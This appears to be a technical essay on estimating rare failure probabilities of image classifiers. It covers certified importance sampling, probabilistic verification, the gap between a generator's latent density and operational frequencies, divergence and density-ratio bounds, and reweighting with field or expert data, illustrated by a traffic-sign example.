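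Deep-PrAE (Arief, Huang et al., 2020) assumes that making an input more extreme never turns a failure into a pass, which the paper calls orthogonal monotonicity. When all failures have positive coordinates, this means that if x fails, every input at least as large as x in every coordinate also fails. So if x passes, the whole box between the origin and x passes, and all failures lie outside the union of these boxes.

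1. Collect a first batch of passing and failing inputs with any rare-event sampler, even a poor one.
2. Train a small neural network to separate them, then move its threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the boxes. The set it labels unsafe now contains every true failure.
3. Find the dominating points of the unsafe set. The first is the point where the input density is highest. The plane through it, perpendicular to its direction from the centre, covers everything on the far side, and the next dominating point is the likeliest one not yet covered. An integer programming solver finds them one by one.
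4. Draw from an equal mixture of normal distributions centred at these points, and compute the weighted probability of the unsafe set.

In the opening example, the dominating points are 4 and −4, and a proposal centred at both would have given the right answer. The last step runs only the small network, so it needs no further tests of the real system. Because the unsafe set is too large, its probability is an upper bound on the failure probability, apart from the sampling error in step 4. With two variables and a failure probability of around 4 × 10⁻²⁴, the bounds contained the true value even though the first batch came from the sampler that had missed half the failures.

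The method requires normal inputs, which suits a latent density. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to other distributions without heavy tails. Monotonicity is harder to satisfy. It is plausible when one car follows another, because harder braking by the leader makes a crash more likely. The latent variables of an image generator generally have no such harmful direction, and in the latent space that Le Coz and colleagues plotted, failures were scattered among the passes. A tester can disprove the assumption by finding one pass that is more extreme than some failure in every coordinate. However, comparable pairs are rare in many dimensions. With 16 variables, the box of one ordinary draw contains another draw (ignoring signs) in about one of every 65,536 pairs, so the boxes also rule out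 very little unless the passes lie far from the centre.

Deep Importance Sampling, a sequel to Deep-PrAE, replaces the upper bound with a closer estimate. In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues use the learned set only to build the proposal, and run the real classifier on every final draw. They tested a traffic-sign classifier on one image per class, with random noise added to each pixel. At the lower noise level, the failure probability was about 0.000002. Their method reached a 10% relative error with 418,983 samples, while naive sampling needed 18,181,798, or 43 times as many. Deep-PrAE used 118,370 samples, but its bound was 14 times the reference value.

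The estimate was within 2% of the reference, but the reference is too imprecise to confirm agreement that close. Its 18 million draws at a probability of 0.000002 contain about 36 failures, which gives a relative error of about 17%. The proposal was also incomplete, because the solver found only 100 dominating points in 72 hours and the true number is far larger. The method doesn't bound the probability of failure around the missing points, and Arief and colleagues call its correctness certificate much weaker than Deep-PrAE's. The experiment added noise to pixels, not to a generator's latent space.

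Later work has improved the efficiency of these proposals more than their coverage. When the proposal is shifted to a dominating point, the number of draws needed still grows as failures get rarer, roughly in proportion to the point's distance from the centre. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, remove this growth by fitting the proposal to the curved boundary around the point, and demonstrate the result with thousands of random inputs. But their guarantees need a smooth boundary and a single dominating point, which they say is hard to verify in high dimensions. If the point isn't dominating, the variance can be higher than with plain sampling. The capped-weight bound of Dietrich and colleagues needs neither condition but takes more draws.

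### Proving part of the space safe

A tester can also reduce the number of samples needed by proving that some regions contain no failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) does this for ordinary programs. Its interval has two error terms, one for the sampled regions and one equal to the total probability mass of the regions not yet resolved. In the paper's example, a fault can occur only for inputs of 50 or more, and one call to a logic solver proves that all smaller inputs are safe. The remaining inputs have a total probability of 0.0057. About 170 failure-free draws from them are then enough to show with 95% confidence that the fault's total probability is below 0.0001, compared with 29,956 draws from the whole distribution. The interval also remains valid whenever the tester stops, unlike the fixed-sample bounds above.

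Their solver handles programs with simple integer arithmetic. For neural networks, the most similar method is *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, which adds up the probability masses of proven pieces. Several older methods also derive probability bounds from a network's weights. These are easily mistaken for bounds on a region's failure probability, but they bound something else.

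PROVEN (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bounds the probability that a classifier scores the correct class above one other class when random noise is added to an input. It finds two linear functions of the input, one always below the margin (the correct class's score minus the other's) and one always above it. When the noise is normal, these functions are also normally distributed, so a formula gives the probability that each is positive. If the lower function has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the margin is positive with a probability of at least 99.87%. The bound has no sampling error, but it covers only noise around a single image and one competing class at a time.

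Newer versions give up some of this certainty to get tighter bounds. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates the range of each neuron by sampling. This brings the linear functions much closer to the margin, but the violation could be large for a small fraction of inputs. *BaB-prob* (2025) divides the problem into cases instead.

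*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) applies ApproxLine in a generator's latent space, to every point on the straight line between two latent vectors, such as the codes of a face and its mirror image. The method follows this line through the generator and the classifier, and splits it wherever a neuron switches on or off. When there are too many pieces, it encloses several of them in a box that carries their combined probability. The total probability of the pieces that lie entirely on the correct side of the classifier's decision is a lower bound on the probability of correct classification, and the total for those at least partly on the correct side is an upper bound.

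The quantity is the share of points on the line that the classifier gets right, with every point equally likely. The upper and lower bounds are both guaranteed to hold, and the method worked on networks with nearly 100,000 neurons. According to Mirman and colleagues, linear bounds like PROVEN's would give only zero here because they must also cover pixel-by-pixel averages of the two images, which don't look like anything recognizable. But a line has zero probability under the latent density, so even a perfect result for it doesn't constrain a region's failure probability. A tester could average over many random lines through the region, but that would bring back sampling error.

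The GREAT Score uses the whole latent density but measures distance rather than failure probability. Li, Chen and Ho (2023) draw latent vectors, generate images and record how far the correct class's probability exceeds the next highest, or zero if the classifier is wrong. They multiply the average gap by √(π/2), about 1.25, to get what is meant to be a lower bound on the mean size of the smallest image change that would alter the classifier's answer. The bound seems too generous because the theorem doesn't limit how quickly the class probabilities can change. A classifier could be fully confident on every generated image and still switch its answer after a tiny change to each one.

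Even if the score is taken at face value, a classifier with a good score can fail often. A classifier with a gap of 0.5 on every image scores 0.63 and never fails, while one with a gap of 0.8 on 90% of images and wrong answers on the other 10% scores 0.90. The score does give a crude upper limit on the failure probability. The gap is at most 1 on correct images and 0 on the others, so the failure probability can't exceed 1 minus the average gap, which is 0.28 for the second classifier. A limit of 0.001 would require an average gap of 0.999. The sampling guarantee is also about the average, and estimating it to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 32,000 images.

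A region estimate needs a bound on the probability that the margin is negative when the latent vector is random within a box. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) comes closest, with guaranteed bounds on the whole distribution of a network's output for random inputs in a box. A tester could treat the generator and the classifier as one network and read off the bounds at a margin of zero. However, the method doesn't yet extend to larger networks, and the combined network is much larger than the classifier alone. Even if it did, the bound would hold only for the chosen latent density. Like the other bounds in this section, it wouldn't cover the error from choosing the wrong density.

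## How wrong is the estimate when the latent density is not the operational frequency?

A million plain draws from the latent density would give an estimate of 0.00167 for the sign classifier's failure probability, with a standard error of about 0.00004. If the car meets signs in different proportions from those the generator produces, the failure probability on the road can differ from this estimate by much more than the standard error.

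The failure probability in operation is a sum much like the latent one:

λ = Σ h(R) × p\*(R) + u × p(U).

Here h(R) is the operational frequency of region R, and p\*(R) is the probability that the classifier fails on the real signs that belong to R. The generator may also be unable to produce some real signs. These make up a share u of operation, and the classifier fails on them with probability p(U). The latent estimate uses the region mass m(R) for h(R), the sampled figure p(R) for p\*(R), and zero for u. It can therefore weight regions wrongly, have the wrong mix of conditions inside a region, or omit conditions.

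### Three errors in the sign example

Suppose the car drives through long, dark winters, and regions A to D have operational frequencies of 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05.

| Region | Region mass | Operational frequency | Latent estimate | Correct weights | Correct weights and mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00007 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00020 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
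| C | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.00090 | 0.00200 | 0.00800 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 | 0.00250 | 0.00250 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00167 | 0.00480 | 0.01080 |

With the operational frequencies as weights, the total is 0.0048, nearly three times the latent estimate. Region D produces 52% of the failures instead of 30%, so engineers relying on the latent estimate would also have started with the wrong region.

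The last column adds a wrong mix of signs within region C. Among the latent draws from C, 90% of the signs are faded, and the classifier always reads them correctly. The other 10% are half hidden by branches, and the classifier fails on one in ten of these, so C's failure probability is 0.01. On the road, half-hidden signs make up 40% of region C, which raises its failure probability to 0.04 and the total to 0.0108. A tester who corrected all four weights perfectly would still report less than half of that total.

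If the tester had made the hidden signs a separate region, the wrong mix would have become a wrong weight, which is easier to correct. Smaller regions always have this effect, but each new region needs its own samples and its own operational frequency. The tester also has to know which difference to split on, and can't learn from C's failure rate that the difference is branches.

Suppose the training images contain no snow, but snow-covered signs make up 1% of the signs the car meets. If the classifier fails on 30% of them, they add 0.003 to the failure probability, bringing the total to 0.0137. No choice of region weights can account for these failures, because no latent draw shows snow.

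If only the region weights are wrong, the failure rate for each region is still correct. The classifier fails on 5% of region D's signs, however often the car drives in the dark. The per-region rates are wrong if the mix of images within a region is wrong. They can also be wrong if the generated images omit some conditions, because an encoder returns a latent vector for any image. A snowy sign might be encoded into region B, which contains no generated images like it, and failures on it would count towards B's failure rate, which was estimated at 0.001.

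### Evidence that latent mass is not data frequency

In a VAE, some of the mismatch arises because the training penalty applies to each image separately. According to *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025), the penalty does not explicitly constrain the mixture of all the encoded images, which can end up with separate clumps and holes.

The average penalty indirectly limits how far the mixture can diverge from the standard normal. It equals that divergence plus the information that latent vectors carry about the images, so the divergence can't exceed the penalty. The limit is loose, though, because the latent vectors of a VAE that reconstructs images well must carry a lot of information, which keeps the penalty large.

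Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, describe "prior holes", parts of latent space that are sampled often under the standard normal but rarely occupied by encoded images. They train an ordinary VAE and then learn a second latent density that follows the encoded images more closely. Sampling from the second density lowered the Fréchet inception distance from 19.3 to 8.1 on handwritten digits and from 48.7 to 35.9 on faces. This distance compares image features from two sets of images and is lower for a closer match. So the standard normal was a poor description of where the images lay, but the scores don't show which conditions it over- or under-represented.

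Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences*, calculates how much a class's latent mass can differ from its share of the data. In his model, a single image represents each class and the decoder is optimal. Training pushes the encoded data towards a mean of zero and a variance of one. Common classes take up most of the space because they count for more in the loss. A rare class gets a narrow region far from the centre, where the standard normal has little mass. In one setting, a class with 5% of the data receives 0.2% of the latent mass, a twenty-fifth of its share. In another, a class with 3% of the data lies between two common ones and receives 5.6%.

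The same model puts too much latent mass on the boundaries between classes. For two equally common classes, the density of encoded data midway between them is about 0.78/R of the standard normal density, where R measures how heavily the loss penalizes confusing the two. At R = 1,000, latent draws land there about 1,300 times as often as encoded images do, and the decoder turns them into blends of the two classes. Failures on these blends would make a latent estimate too high, while giving rare classes too little latent mass would often make it too low.

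Real networks may not follow this model. When Kalinin trained a small VAE on the digits 0 and 1, the boundary he measured narrowed under stronger regularization, whereas the model predicts that it widens. He attributes this partly to measuring only the encoded means. The factor of 25 is therefore better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect usually is.

Asperti and Tonelli (2022), in *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, also found an uneven spread, using a VAE trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They divided the space of its seven most informative latent variables into 128 sectors, one for each combination of positive and negative signs, and counted only points beyond a set distance from the centre. The sectors all have the same mass under a standard normal density, but the encoded photographs were "far from uniform" across them.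 Asperti and Tonelli don't give the counts, so the result confirms the mismatch but doesn't show its size. The empty cells that Byun and Rayadurgam found among their encoded digits are a rough measurement of the same effect.

### How far generated images drift from real ones

Generative adversarial networks and diffusion models don't need an encoder, so a tester has to compare their output with real images. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. They trained diffusion models on CelebA and on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs, and generated 10,000 images from each model. They used the same classifier to label the generated images and held-out real ones, then compared how often each attribute appeared in the two sets.

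The average difference was 0.71 percentage points on CelebA and 0.98 on DeepFashion for attributes that are clearly present or absent, and 3.25 and 4.73 points for attributes that lie on a spectrum. BigGAN, a generative adversarial network, had larger shifts than the best diffusion model despite a similar image-quality score. The shifts also didn't change in step with the quality scores during training, so a tester can't assume that the generator with the best-looking images has the right frequencies.

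Zhang and colleagues call these shifts small, which is fair for common attributes but not for rare ones. Suppose the darkness of real images follows a normal distribution, and the generator's images are darker by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of images darker than the real average rises by 4 percentage points. The share more than two standard deviations darker than that average rises by only 0.6 points, but this is a relative increase of 26%. Beyond four standard deviations, the relative increase is 52%. Rare failures tend to lie in such tails, where a small absolute shift can be a large relative one. Darkness and fading are also spectrum attributes, the kind that shifted most.

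The labels add some uncertainty. The classifier was right on about 92% of CelebA attributes, and attributes that vary along a spectrum have many images near the classifier's boundary, where a slight change in an image flips its label. Some of the larger shifts may therefore reflect only small changes in appearance.

Asperti and Tonelli tested a StyleGAN generator trained on CelebA-HQ for missing conditions. They searched for latent vectors that would reproduce photographs from the extreme sectors of CelebA. The average squared error was 0.251, compared with 0.026 for images that StyleGAN had generated. A gradient search also reproduced the generated images almost perfectly but failed on the photographs. A failed search doesn't prove that no suitable vector exists, but the failure of two methods that work on generated images is fairly strong evidence. Asperti and Tonelli conclude that these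 photographs are outside the generator's range or severely under-represented in it, and suspect that the training data is the cause.

### A perfect generator copies its training set

CelebA-HQ contains 30,000 images selected, partly for quality, from the more than 200,000 in CelebA. A generator that reproduced CelebA-HQ perfectly would still produce too few blurred or oddly lit faces. Its latent density would match the frequencies in its training data, but the selection would already have changed those frequencies.

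The winter figures in the sign example could arise in the same way. If the sign archive contains the four kinds of sign in proportions of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, a perfect generator gives 0.00167, which is the correct failure probability for a random image from the archive. But the car's cameras don't sample from the archive, whose photographers may have worked mostly in summer, discarded unreadable shots or collected extra examples of rare signs. A generator that makes all classes equally likely changes the mix again.

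The unit of counting also matters. A car approaching a sign films it many times, mostly from far away. If the archive keeps one clear frame per sign, its frequencies are per sign, but a failure probability per frame also depends on how often signs appear distant and tiny. Operating conditions also change with the season and with each new country where the carmaker sells, while the training set stays the same.

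The two gaps multiply, because the ratio of operational to latent density is the ratio of operational to training density times the ratio of training to latent density. If a class's latent mass is 25 times smaller than its training frequency, as in Kalinin's model, and the class is five times as common in operation as in the training set, latent draws under-represent it by a factor of 125.

Lu (2026) makes the general argument in *One Probability, Two Roles*, a preprint he labels a work in progress. He distinguishes the probability law of the real data from the law of a generator trained on them. Repeated draws from the generator support claims about frequencies under the generator's law, but extending those claims to the real law requires assumptions that the draws can't justify.

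Lu objects to the common practice of justifying the transfer by checking that generated and real data agree on a few summaries, such as averages, because many different distributions share the same summaries. In the sign example, a generator could match the operational frequencies of all four regions and still give a total of 0.0048 when the true value is 0.0108, because those frequencies don't distinguish the branches within region C.

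Lu also asks what stays fixed when the tester repeats the sampling. A region's failure probability applies only to one version of the generator. If engineers retrain the generator every month, the latent density remains a standard normal, but the box that used to produce dark signs may now produce something else.

### What a distance can guarantee

A latent density close to the operational distribution can still give a poor estimate of the probability of a rare failure. How far off the estimate can be depends heavily on how the tester measures the distance between the two distributions.

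The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Failure is one such event, so if the distance is δ and the latent failure probability is P,

λ ≤ P + δ.

If P is one in a million and δ = 0.05, the true failure rate could be 5%. This happens if 5% of operation consists of inputs that always fail and that the generator almost never produces. To support a claim near one in a million, δ must be about that small. Comparisons using 10,000 images can't show this, because the sampling error for an attribute that half the images have is 0.5 percentage points. In the sign example, the region weights imply that δ is at least 0.20, so the true failure rate could be 20%.

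Bounding the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the operational distribution from the latent one hardly limits the error any better. With a divergence of 0.1, the true rate can still be as high as about 1.2% when P is one in a million.

The chi-square divergence gives a stronger bound because it penalises large density ratios more heavily. Let r(z) = h(z)/f(z) be the operational density divided by the latent density at z, and let I(z) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The operational failure probability is then the average of I(z) × r(z) over latent draws. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of this average is at most the average of I² times the average of r². Since I² equals I, its average is P. The average of r is 1, and the chi-square divergence χ² is the average of (r − 1)², so the average of r² is 1 + χ². Therefore

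λ ≤ √(P(1 + χ²)).

With P equal to one in a million and χ² = 1, the bound on λ is √0.000002, or about 0.0014. Subtracting the averages before applying the inequality gives the sharper bound λ ≤ P + √(χ² P(1 − P)), or about 0.0010. λ reaches this value when failing inputs are about 1,000 times as common in operation as among latent draws and all other inputs are slightly rarer, so P can be about 1,000 times too low at a divergence of 1.

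The bound scales with the square root of P, so when the latent estimate falls by a factor of 100, the bound falls only by a factor of 10. A bound based on the fourth power of r instead of the square would scale with P^(3/4), but the tester would need to know the average of r⁴, which depends even more on rare large ratios.

The Fréchet inception distance doesn't give a bound. It treats the image features as normally distributed and compares the two distributions, so a failure that affects one image in a million barely changes the result. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, warn that such single-number measures can miss discrepancies confined to a small part of the data.

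### What a cap on the density ratio gives

Suppose the tester knows that no input is more than M times as common in operation as among the latent draws, so that r(z) ≤ M everywhere. Then the average of I × r is at most M times the average of I, and

λ ≤ M × P.

| Latent estimate | Total variation distance of 0.05 | Chi-square divergence of 1 | Density ratio of at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
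| 0.0001 | 0.0501 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 0.050001 | 0.0014 | 0.00001 |

Only the cap on the ratio of operational frequency to latent density gives a bound that stays proportional to the estimate, however rare the failures are. When failures are common, the total variation distance gives a tighter bound.

A cap is difficult to establish because ratios computed from coarse regions can understate it but not overstate it. In the sign example, the largest ratio of operational frequency to region mass is 5, for region D. Using 5 as the cap gives a limit of 0.0084, below the true rate of 0.0108. The correct cap is 8.9, because hidden signs account for 8% of operation and only 0.9% of latent draws. That ratio does not show in the figures for region C as a whole. A cap of 8.9 gives a valid limit of 0.0149.

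A strict cap often doesn't exist. If one latent variable has a mean of 0.1 in operation instead of 0, the density ratio is exp(0.1z − 0.005), which grows without limit as z increases. A more useful version allows exceptions:

λ ≤ M × P + v,

where v is the share of operation in which the ratio exceeds M. It holds because inputs below the cap contribute at most M × P and the others at most their whole share. For a network that fails when z exceeds 4, the latent probability is 0.0000317 and the operational one 0.0000481. The ratio is at most 1.82 for z up to 6, and only about two operational inputs in a billion lie beyond that. The limit is therefore 0.000058. The total variation bound for the same small shift is 0.04, and the chi-square bound is 0.0057.

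Conditions the generator cannot produce have an infinite ratio, so their whole share belongs in v. If 1% of the signs the car meets are snowy and the generator cannot produce snow, no number of latent draws can support a limit below 0.01 on the failure probability without evidence from snowy signs. To show with 95% confidence that at most one operational image in 1,000 is beyond the generator's range, the tester would need 2,995 random operational images, all of which the generator can reproduce. A search like Asperti and Tonelli's could check each image, though someone has to decide how close a reproduction must be.

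Diefenbacher and colleagues describe how to estimate the ratio from samples. The tester trains a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated examples. If it outputs a probability C that an example is real, the estimated ratio is C/(1 − C), so an output of 0.9 means that such examples are about nine times as common in reality as among the generated ones. Unlike a single distance, the ratio can show where the two distributions differ. The review concerns physics, where accurate simulations can supply the reference data. For the sign classifier, the real images must come from operation, because archive images would give only the ratio of training density to latent density.

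Image classifiers may also learn the wrong difference between real and generated signs. VAEs tend to make blurry pictures, so a classifier could separate the two almost perfectly by detecting blur. Its ratios would then be enormous for every real sign and contain no information about darkness or branches. Comparing encoded latent vectors or measured properties, such as brightness, seems safer, although it covers only what those numbers capture. The largest estimated ratio is also not a proven upper bound. A condition with a frequency of 0.0001 appears about once in 10,000 operational images, too rarely for the classifier to learn its ratio.

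### The assumption in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, allows statistical tests to support a failure probability under stated conditions. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions for systems that act only on occasional demands: the test data follow the same distribution as the demands in operation, the test runs are independent, an adequate mechanism detects failures, there are more than 100 tests, and none of them fails.

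It is easy to generate enough independent tests, and whether their failures are detected depends on the oracle. Meeting the first condition requires showing that the latent density, passed through the generator, reproduces the operational frequency of inputs. The evidence above suggests that it rarely will without correction.

Bishop and Povyakalo calculate what happens to a confidence bound when the first condition fails. They divide demands into classes, each with an unknown failure probability of its own. After a run without failures, they consider every set of class probabilities that would have given such a run a chance of at least α, and find the one that is worst for operation. To a close approximation, the worst case concentrates all the failure probability in the class with the most operational use per test. If n(R) is the number of tests in class R, the upper bound at confidence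 1 − α is

λ ≤ ln(1/α) × max h(R)/n(R).

If the test shares match the operational frequencies, this bound is ln(1/α)/N, or about 3/N at 95% confidence. Otherwise it is multiplied by the largest ratio of operational frequency to test share, which is the cap M applied to classes.

In their example, 3,000 clean tests cover five classes, one of which has only six tests. When the test and operational frequencies match, the 95% bound is 0.0010. If the neglected class makes up 10.2% of operation instead of 0.2%, the formula gives 0.051 and an exact calculation gives 0.040, about forty times the original bound. Adding 300 clean tests of that class lowers the bound to 0.0022. Adding 300 to every class restores 0.0010, even if the operational frequency of any class is up to 10 percentage points higher than expected. Moderate over-testing of rare classes therefore protects against wrong weights with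 little extra effort, and a generator makes it easy because the tester can sample any region at will.

Bishop and Povyakalo show that the same bound applies to classes of program inputs, so it also suits latent regions. Suppose an improved sign classifier passes 3,000 latent draws, about 30 of them from region D. Region D is five times as common under the winter frequencies, so the bound rises from 0.0010 to 0.0050. But the calculation assumes that each class has the same failure probability in testing as in operation, so it doesn't account for a wrong mix of inputs within a class. About 27 of the same draws show the hidden signs of region C. Treating them as a separate class raises the bound to 0.0089, but a tester who doesn't know about the branches will report 0.0050.

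## Can region estimates be reweighted with operational frequencies?

Correcting wrong region weights takes no new runs of the classifier. The tester keeps the failure rate measured in each region and replaces the region masses in the sum:

λ̂ = Σ ĥ(R) × p̂(R),

where ĥ(R) is the estimated operational frequency of region R and p̂(R) is its estimated conditional failure probability. This is how the winter figures turned a latent estimate of 0.00167 into 0.0048. The tester can also give each latent draw in region R the weight ĥ(R)/m(R), as in importance sampling. A draw from region D then counts five times and a draw from A 0.71 times. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification.

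Reweighting old draws loses some precision. With a million latent draws, the standard error of the 0.0048 estimate is 0.00013, nearly twice what a million draws in the operational proportions would give, because only about 10,000 of the old draws are in region D.

The reweighted sum equals the operational failure probability if the regions cover every input that occurs in operation, the frequencies are right, and the classifier fails on generated signs from each region as often as on the real signs that belong there. Even with a perfect generator, the last requirement usually means that the mix of conditions inside each region must match the mix on the road, unless the classifier fails equally often on everything in the region. It does not do so in region C, which contains faded and half-hidden signs. The mix of sign classes matters too. If it differs between the generator and the road, the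 tester needs a frequency for each combination of region and class, so four regions and ten classes require 40 frequencies.

### Counting field images

The most direct source of frequencies is a random sample of images from the car's cameras, with no labels needed. The tester encodes each image, notes which region its latent vector falls in, and divides each region's count by the total number of images.

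If the images are independent, the error in the total that comes from the counts has variance

(Σ h(R) p(R)² − λ²) / F,

where F is the number of field images. In the sign example, 1,000 field images give a standard error of 0.00035, or 7% of the total. Measuring the failure rate directly on labelled field images would take about 39,000 of them for the same precision. This is the main attraction of reweighting, although the figure assumes that the region estimates are exact.

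Field images are rarely independent. A thousand frames from 20 drives may contain little more information about the weather than 20 images. The tester should therefore estimate the uncertainty from the variation between drives.

Encoding errors matter most in regions with a high failure probability. If the encoder puts a fifth of the real signs from region D into B, the estimate falls from 0.0048 to 0.0043. To measure such errors, the tester can generate images from each region, encode them and count how many return to that region. But this check covers only images that the generator can make, so the tester can't use it to find out where the encoder puts snowy signs.

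The encoder is unnecessary if the logs record the driving conditions. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe such logs in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Every decision by a vehicle's safety monitor has tags for the driving conditions, such as dry daylight in a city at 10 to 15 metres per second. The tester can count these tags directly, but then has to sort the generated images by the same tags.

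Frequencies also change after deployment. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) pools counts from a fleet of self-driving cars, which updates the profile faster than any single car could. The method adds new counts to old ones, so a long history can hide a recent change. If region D made up 1% of the first 90,000 images and 5% of the latest 10,000, the pooled figure is 1.4%. A tester preparing for winter should use the 5% figure.

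### Estimating a density

Counting works for a handful of regions, but with tens of thousands of cells, most counts are zero. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, instead estimate a smooth density from operational data. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small bump of probability on each data point and averages the bumps:

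Ôp(x) = (1/(nb)) Σ K((x − Xⱼ)/b).

In this one-variable formula, n is the number of data points Xⱼ, K is the shape of the bump, and b is its width, called the bandwidth. A cell's frequency is the density at its centre times its volume. The data need no labels, and Zhao and colleagues suggest historical records, simulations and expert adjustment as sources.

This became the reliability model of Dong and colleagues, whose synthetic example with 62,500 cells gave a failure probability of 0.0049. To get a confidence bound, they assume that the estimates of the cells' frequencies Opᵢ and misclassification probabilities λᵢ are all independent, so the variance of the total is the sum over cells of

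E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ],

where E is the estimate and V its variance. Zhao and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is hard to justify. Neighbouring cells get their frequencies from the same data points, so their errors rise and fall together. If the errors of all 62,500 products moved together, the standard deviation could be up to 250 times larger than the formula gives.

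The published bounds look much too tight. In the synthetic example, the estimate is 0.004891 and the 97.5% upper bound is 0.004899. The formula gives this bound only if the reported variance of 0.000004 is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, as labelled, the bound should be about 0.0088.

The classifier's error on its test set was 0.0180, nearly four times the estimate. On two other synthetic sets, the test errors were 0.0800 and 0.0079, against estimates of 0.0083 and 0.0052. Dong and colleagues attribute such gaps to the robustness of the classifiers. But they assume that their data follow the operational profile, and under that assumption the test error is an unbiased estimate of the same probability. Unless the test sets were very small, the model is missing failures. A likely cause is the vote that labels empty cells, which misses consistent errors. The gap was widest on the sparse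 data set and narrowest on the dense one, which fits this explanation.

### Densities for images

For images, both versions of the model train a VAE and fit the density to the encoded images, with 8 latent variables for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Even 16 variables are a lot for a kernel density estimate. Under the standard theory, halving its error takes 8 times as much data with 2 variables and 1,024 times as much with 16. Halving the error of a region's count takes four times as much data, regardless of the number of variables.

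Zhao and colleagues rank the latent cells by estimated frequency and test only the most frequent ones, 170,000 cells for MNIST. The estimated failure probability was 0.037 when weighted by frequency and 0.107 with equal weights. For the untested cells, they suggest assuming either a worst-case failure probability of 1 or the average of the tested cells. The worst case is safe, but if the tested cells hold 99% of the operational probability, it adds 0.01 to the total, which rules out any claim near 0.001. The average assumes that the classifier does as well on rare inputs as on common ones, which is uncertain.

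Dong and colleagues replaced the ranking with random sampling. They pick k encoded images from the data set, decode each one, estimate the failure probability in a small box of pixel values around it, and average the estimates, weighting each by the density at its image. This seems to count the frequencies twice. If the data follow the operational profile, a random pick already favours common inputs, and weighting by density favours them again. Suppose two cells of equal size account for 90% and 10% of operational inputs, with failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01. The true total is 0.0019, but this procedure would give about 0.0011. The unweighted average, which Dong and colleagues report only for comparison, would be right. Density weights would be correct if the tester picked cells uniformly over latent space.

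The mix problem also arises within each cell, on a smaller scale. Both papers assume that inputs are spread uniformly within a cell, but note that real variation, such as in lighting, may follow another distribution.

### Expert models

When there is little field data, experts can describe the operating conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a technical report from a German software company, illustrates the need with a classifier that recognizes 85% of dogs and 95% of cats. One tester measures an accuracy of 94% on 100 dogs and 900 cats, and another measures 86% on 900 dogs and 100 cats. The seller promised 90%, so the testers disagree about whether the product is good enough. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and with those weights both testers get 90.7%.

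Even this small example depends on an assumption about frequencies. The ratio of three to four is for animals, but the classifier receives photographs. If people photograph their dogs more often than their cats, the accuracy in use is lower.

Wiesbrock's main example is an automatic train, whose conditions include the weather, the track, signals and people. He starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can appear and the properties they can have. Each combination of properties is a class, and a probabilistically extended ontology assigns every class a probability. There are too many classes for anyone to write down the probabilities by hand, so experts give the distribution of each property separately and describe how the properties depend on one another. An algorithm then computes the joint distribution.

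Dependencies between operating conditions can matter as much as the frequency of each condition. Suppose 30% of a car's driving is at night and 20% is in rain. If the two were independent, 6% would be in rain at night, but the separate figures allow anything from 0% to 20%. If the failure probability in rain at night is 0.05, those conditions could contribute between 0 and 0.01 to the overall failure probability.

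Wiesbrock's rule is to keep refining the classes until the classifier probably fails equally often on all samples from a class, which he calls the uniformity hypothesis. A wrong mix would be harmless in such a class. In region C, the rule would require separating hidden signs from faded ones. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly apply the rule systematically. He argues that any approximation of the population is better than none, and says that in earlier experiments even rough models did better than combinatorial selection. His general claim is too strong, because a model that puts too little weight on the bad conditions can be further from the truth than equal weights.

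To reweight existing tests, Wiesbrock assigns each one to a class and compares the class's share of the tests with its modelled probability. This works only if every class that occurs in operation with non-negligible probability has some tests. Unlike field counts from an encoder, an expert list of classes lets the tester see which ones have no tests. For example, if the list includes snow at 1% and the generator has produced no snowy signs, the tester must either find snowy images or add 0.01 to the bound.

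For latent regions, the tester still has to match named conditions to boxes of latent vectors. It is probably easier to label a sample of generated images by condition and define the regions by those labels instead of boxes.

### A bound for failure-free tests

A tester who reweights the estimate also needs to reweight its confidence bound. For tests without failures, Bishop and Povyakalo multiplied the usual limit by the largest ratio of operational frequency to test share, a bound that has a short derivation.

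Suppose region R gets n(R) independent tests and none fails anywhere. If the true failure probabilities are p(R), the chance of this result is the product of (1 − p(R))ⁿ⁽ᴿ⁾ over all regions. At confidence 1 − α, the tester rules out every set of probabilities for which that chance is below α. Because (1 − p)ⁿ is at most exp(−np), every set that remains satisfies

Σ n(R) p(R) ≤ ln(1/α).

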